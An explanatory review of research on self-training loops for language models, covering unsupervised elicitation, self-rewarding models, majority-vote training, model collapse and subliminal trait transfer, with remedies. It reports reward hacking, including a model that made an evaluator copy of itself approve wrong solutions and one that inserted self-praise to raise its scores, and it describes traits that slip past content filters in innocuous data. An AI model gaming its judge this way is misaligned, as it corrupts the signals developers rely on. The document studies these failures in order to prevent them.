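Wen and colleagues designed a task to make ICM fail. In each pair of poems, they counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's judgements of quality did not depend on whether a poem mentioned the sun.

A worse failure is a confident labelling of the wrong property. Suppose a pool contains eight political claims, and the model can predict each label with probability 0.95 if the labels follow the speaker's party, but only 0.75 if they follow the facts. The two scores are

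$$8\ln 0.95 \approx -0.41 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 8\ln 0.75 \approx -2.30$$

so the party labels win. Checking for contradictions may not help, because party labels can be perfectly consistent.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found this in practice. They tested the simpler loop, in which a model's labels become its next demonstrations, along with several methods that read labels from a model's internal activity. They did not test ICM itself or fine-tune a model on the labels. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched political leaning better than truth. On maths problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding extra punctuation reduced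 accuracy much less.

The balance of the pool mattered too. The researchers asked the methods to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones after seeing training sets that were at least 99% safe, an imbalance common in real pools. Every method that relied on those sets scored 0.75 or less, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method that instead learned from correct labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model.

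In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) defend the approach in theory, arguing that the supervision comes from pretraining. A conspiracy theory may be self-consistent, but it conflicts with much of what the model has read, so labels that follow it should be hard to predict. They also prove that, within a family of methods that favour simple sets of labels, using a pretrained model as the guide gives the best worst-case guarantee of a certain kind. They acknowledge that this doesn't show it works best in practice, and they leave open whether pretraining is enough to single out the right labels. The argument seems weakest for widespread errors and for properties like political leaning, which pretraining also teaches.

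Their own experiment shows how unstable the process can be. Without further training, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly rewrote its answers to 100 maths problems, with its other answers in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but picking that round requires the correct answers. The runs were more stable when half of the new answers came from the original prompt, which ties the loop to its starting point but adds no outside information.

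### A model that rewards itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of the full loop with Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them against written criteria, without demonstrations. It then trained on pairs, each containing the highest- and lowest-rated answers to one prompt.

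| Measure | Human seed data | After 1 self-rewarded round | After 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The judge improved along with the answers, which is encouraging, but most of its improvement came from human data. The examples of grading had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two self-rewarded rounds added three points.

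The win rates are harder to interpret because the answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 may have favored longer answers. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts agreed with GPT-4, but people can prefer longer answers too. The grading criteria also gave a point to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so the loop favors model-like text. Training on pairs of good and bad answers helped, but adding only the best answers to the training data did not. This matters for filters because discarding bad examples removes half of each pair.

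*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of reasoning, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematical problems. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, but the reward it analyses is the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer. This reward favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability. If each round squares the probabilities of two possible answers and rescales them, the probability of one answer rises from 0.6 to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, whether or not that answer is correct.

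### Sharpening, then collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) replaced the judge with a vote among the model's own answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered each maths problem 32 times, with no demonstrations, and training rewarded the answers that matched the most common one, whether or not it was correct. The method therefore helps on problems where the model is usually right and hurts on those where it usually makes the same mistake.

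For a while, rewarding the model for agreeing with itself worked about as well as training with the correct answers, and accuracy on new problems roughly doubled. On the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Giving the same answer every time maximizes this reward because the model's answers then always agree.

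*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concludes that all rewards derived from the model itself sharpen its initial preferences without giving it new knowledge. The paper still finds these rewards useful on small, specialised datasets, where training can avoid collapse even if all the initial preferences are wrong.

A written verdict can fail in the same way as a vote. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make a copy of itself, acting as evaluator, answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, and the reasoning became formulaic. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that could raise its scores by inserting praise for itself. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites a case in which scores rose and quality fell over repeated rounds of judging, with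 no change to the weights. So a loop that only supplies the model's next demonstrations, without updating its weights, isn't safe either.

Updating the judge can help. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) reports that a model exploited a fixed judge, and that retraining the judge on real or self-generated data greatly reduced the problem. Progress still levelled off, apparently at the limit of what the judge could verify.

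Most of these experiments used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and has many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. When a filter sorts a fixed pool, the model has no such chance within a round, but it does in the next round if the trained model writes the new pool.

### What the theory of repeated training predicts

Training a model repeatedly on its own output can degrade it even when the filter has no bias. This problem is called model collapse, and sampling is part of the cause. If a rare type of answer makes up 1% of a model's output, a random sample of 100 will contain none of it 37% of the time. A model that trains only on that sample may stop producing the type altogether, leaving later filters no examples of it to select.

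Filtering changes where the process ends up. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated training on curated data maximises the expected reward under the standard used for curation. This matches the 60–40 example, in which the favoured type eventually takes over. The loop moves towards what people like if they do the choosing, which may be the aim, but towards what the model rates highly if the model chooses. The paper also proves stability results for loops that include some real data in every round, as in the lower rows of the earlier table.

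The quality of verification matters more than the quantity of data. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a small model trained on 10 million unverified arithmetic examples from another model, 50 times as much data as that generator had trained on, and still performed worse than the generator. With verification, performance improved steadily. On a scale where 0.5 means random selection and 1 means a perfect verifier, the new model overtook the generator at about 0.6. So even a fairly weak verifier can make the new model better than the generator, provided that its verdicts correlate somewhat with the truth.

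*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that performance improved at first and then declined when every round used the same amount of filtered synthetic data. Increasing the amount each round gave steadier progress, though very long fine-tuning still did some damage.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data beat even the full human-written dataset in some settings. Synthetic data is therefore not inherently harmful, and the results depend on who or what verifies it.

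### Traits that a reader can't see

All of these filters assume that a sufficiently careful reader can recognise a bad example. Subliminal learning violates this assumption. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and then had it continue number sequences. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes acquired the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes students that named the cat as their favourite animal and also gave answers such as "Purrfect!"

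The numbers contained no mention of cats, and Cloud and colleagues had also filtered the data. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same model, and a short calculation suggests why. Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and treat the teacher's trait as a small change $\Delta$ to those weights. For a prompt $x$, the teacher's output differs from the student's by roughly $J_x\Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ gives the effect of each weight on the output. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ that moves the student's output towards the teacher's changes the weights by $\eta J_x^\top J_x \Delta$, and

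$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta J_x^\top J_x \Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the trait, whatever the prompt is about. If the two models start with different weights, the same change $\Delta$ need not have the same effect on the student, so the argument fails.

Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, but they disagree about how general it is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

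If the effect occurs in practice, developers can't rely on a filter that only reads content to stop it. A judge shown "845, 778, 982" would find nothing wrong with it, even after a hundred graded demonstrations. The risk should be highest in self-filtering, because the model that writes the data and the model that trains on it usually share a starting point. The developer needs to know which model wrote each example, and to test the trained model for unwanted traits as well as inspecting its data. Using a generator from an unrelated family should help, for the same reason it helps with self-preference.

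### Comparing the remedies

The remedies for a drifting loop differ mainly in the outside information they add.

| Remedy | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether the final answer is right | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Running code | Whether the program passes its tests | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Fresh human labels | People's judgement of the latest candidates | Errors that people overlook or share with the judge |
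| Frozen trusted set | A fixed standard | New kinds of candidate and new kinds of error |
| Unfiltered outside data | The original mix of topics and styles | Whether any given example is right |

Answer keys and tests are the best option where they exist, because a persuasive wrong answer still fails. They don't need to cover every prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator the correct answers to just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. *Qwen-AgentWorld* bases part of its reward on a rule-based check that praise can't influence. If the model writes the tests as well as the code, though, the tests are much less independent.

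Fresh human labels are expensive, but they are the only remedy in the table that can address a new fault in open-ended text. They have to come from the current round, because labels collected before a model learned, for example, to open every answer with a compliment contain no examples of that fault.

A frozen trusted set is cheaper and works well for deciding when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to find where performance peaks before it collapses. The set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer compares 20 versions of a model on 200 questions, each version's true accuracy is 70%, and their errors are independent. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the best of the 20 will typically score about 76%. Versions of one model share many errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't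 remove it. The final test therefore needs fresh problems, as does the final test of a filter's threshold. Trusted examples can also serve as permanent demonstrations for the judge, so that its standard doesn't come from the model it is grading.

Unfiltered outside data is the easiest remedy to add and the least targeted. It keeps rare topics and styles in the training set, and it limited the favoured type to 59% in the example above. But it has its own errors, and many web pages now contain text written by the same family of models. To counteract the model's preferences, the data has to come from a source that the loop has not already shaped, such as an archive from before the model's release.
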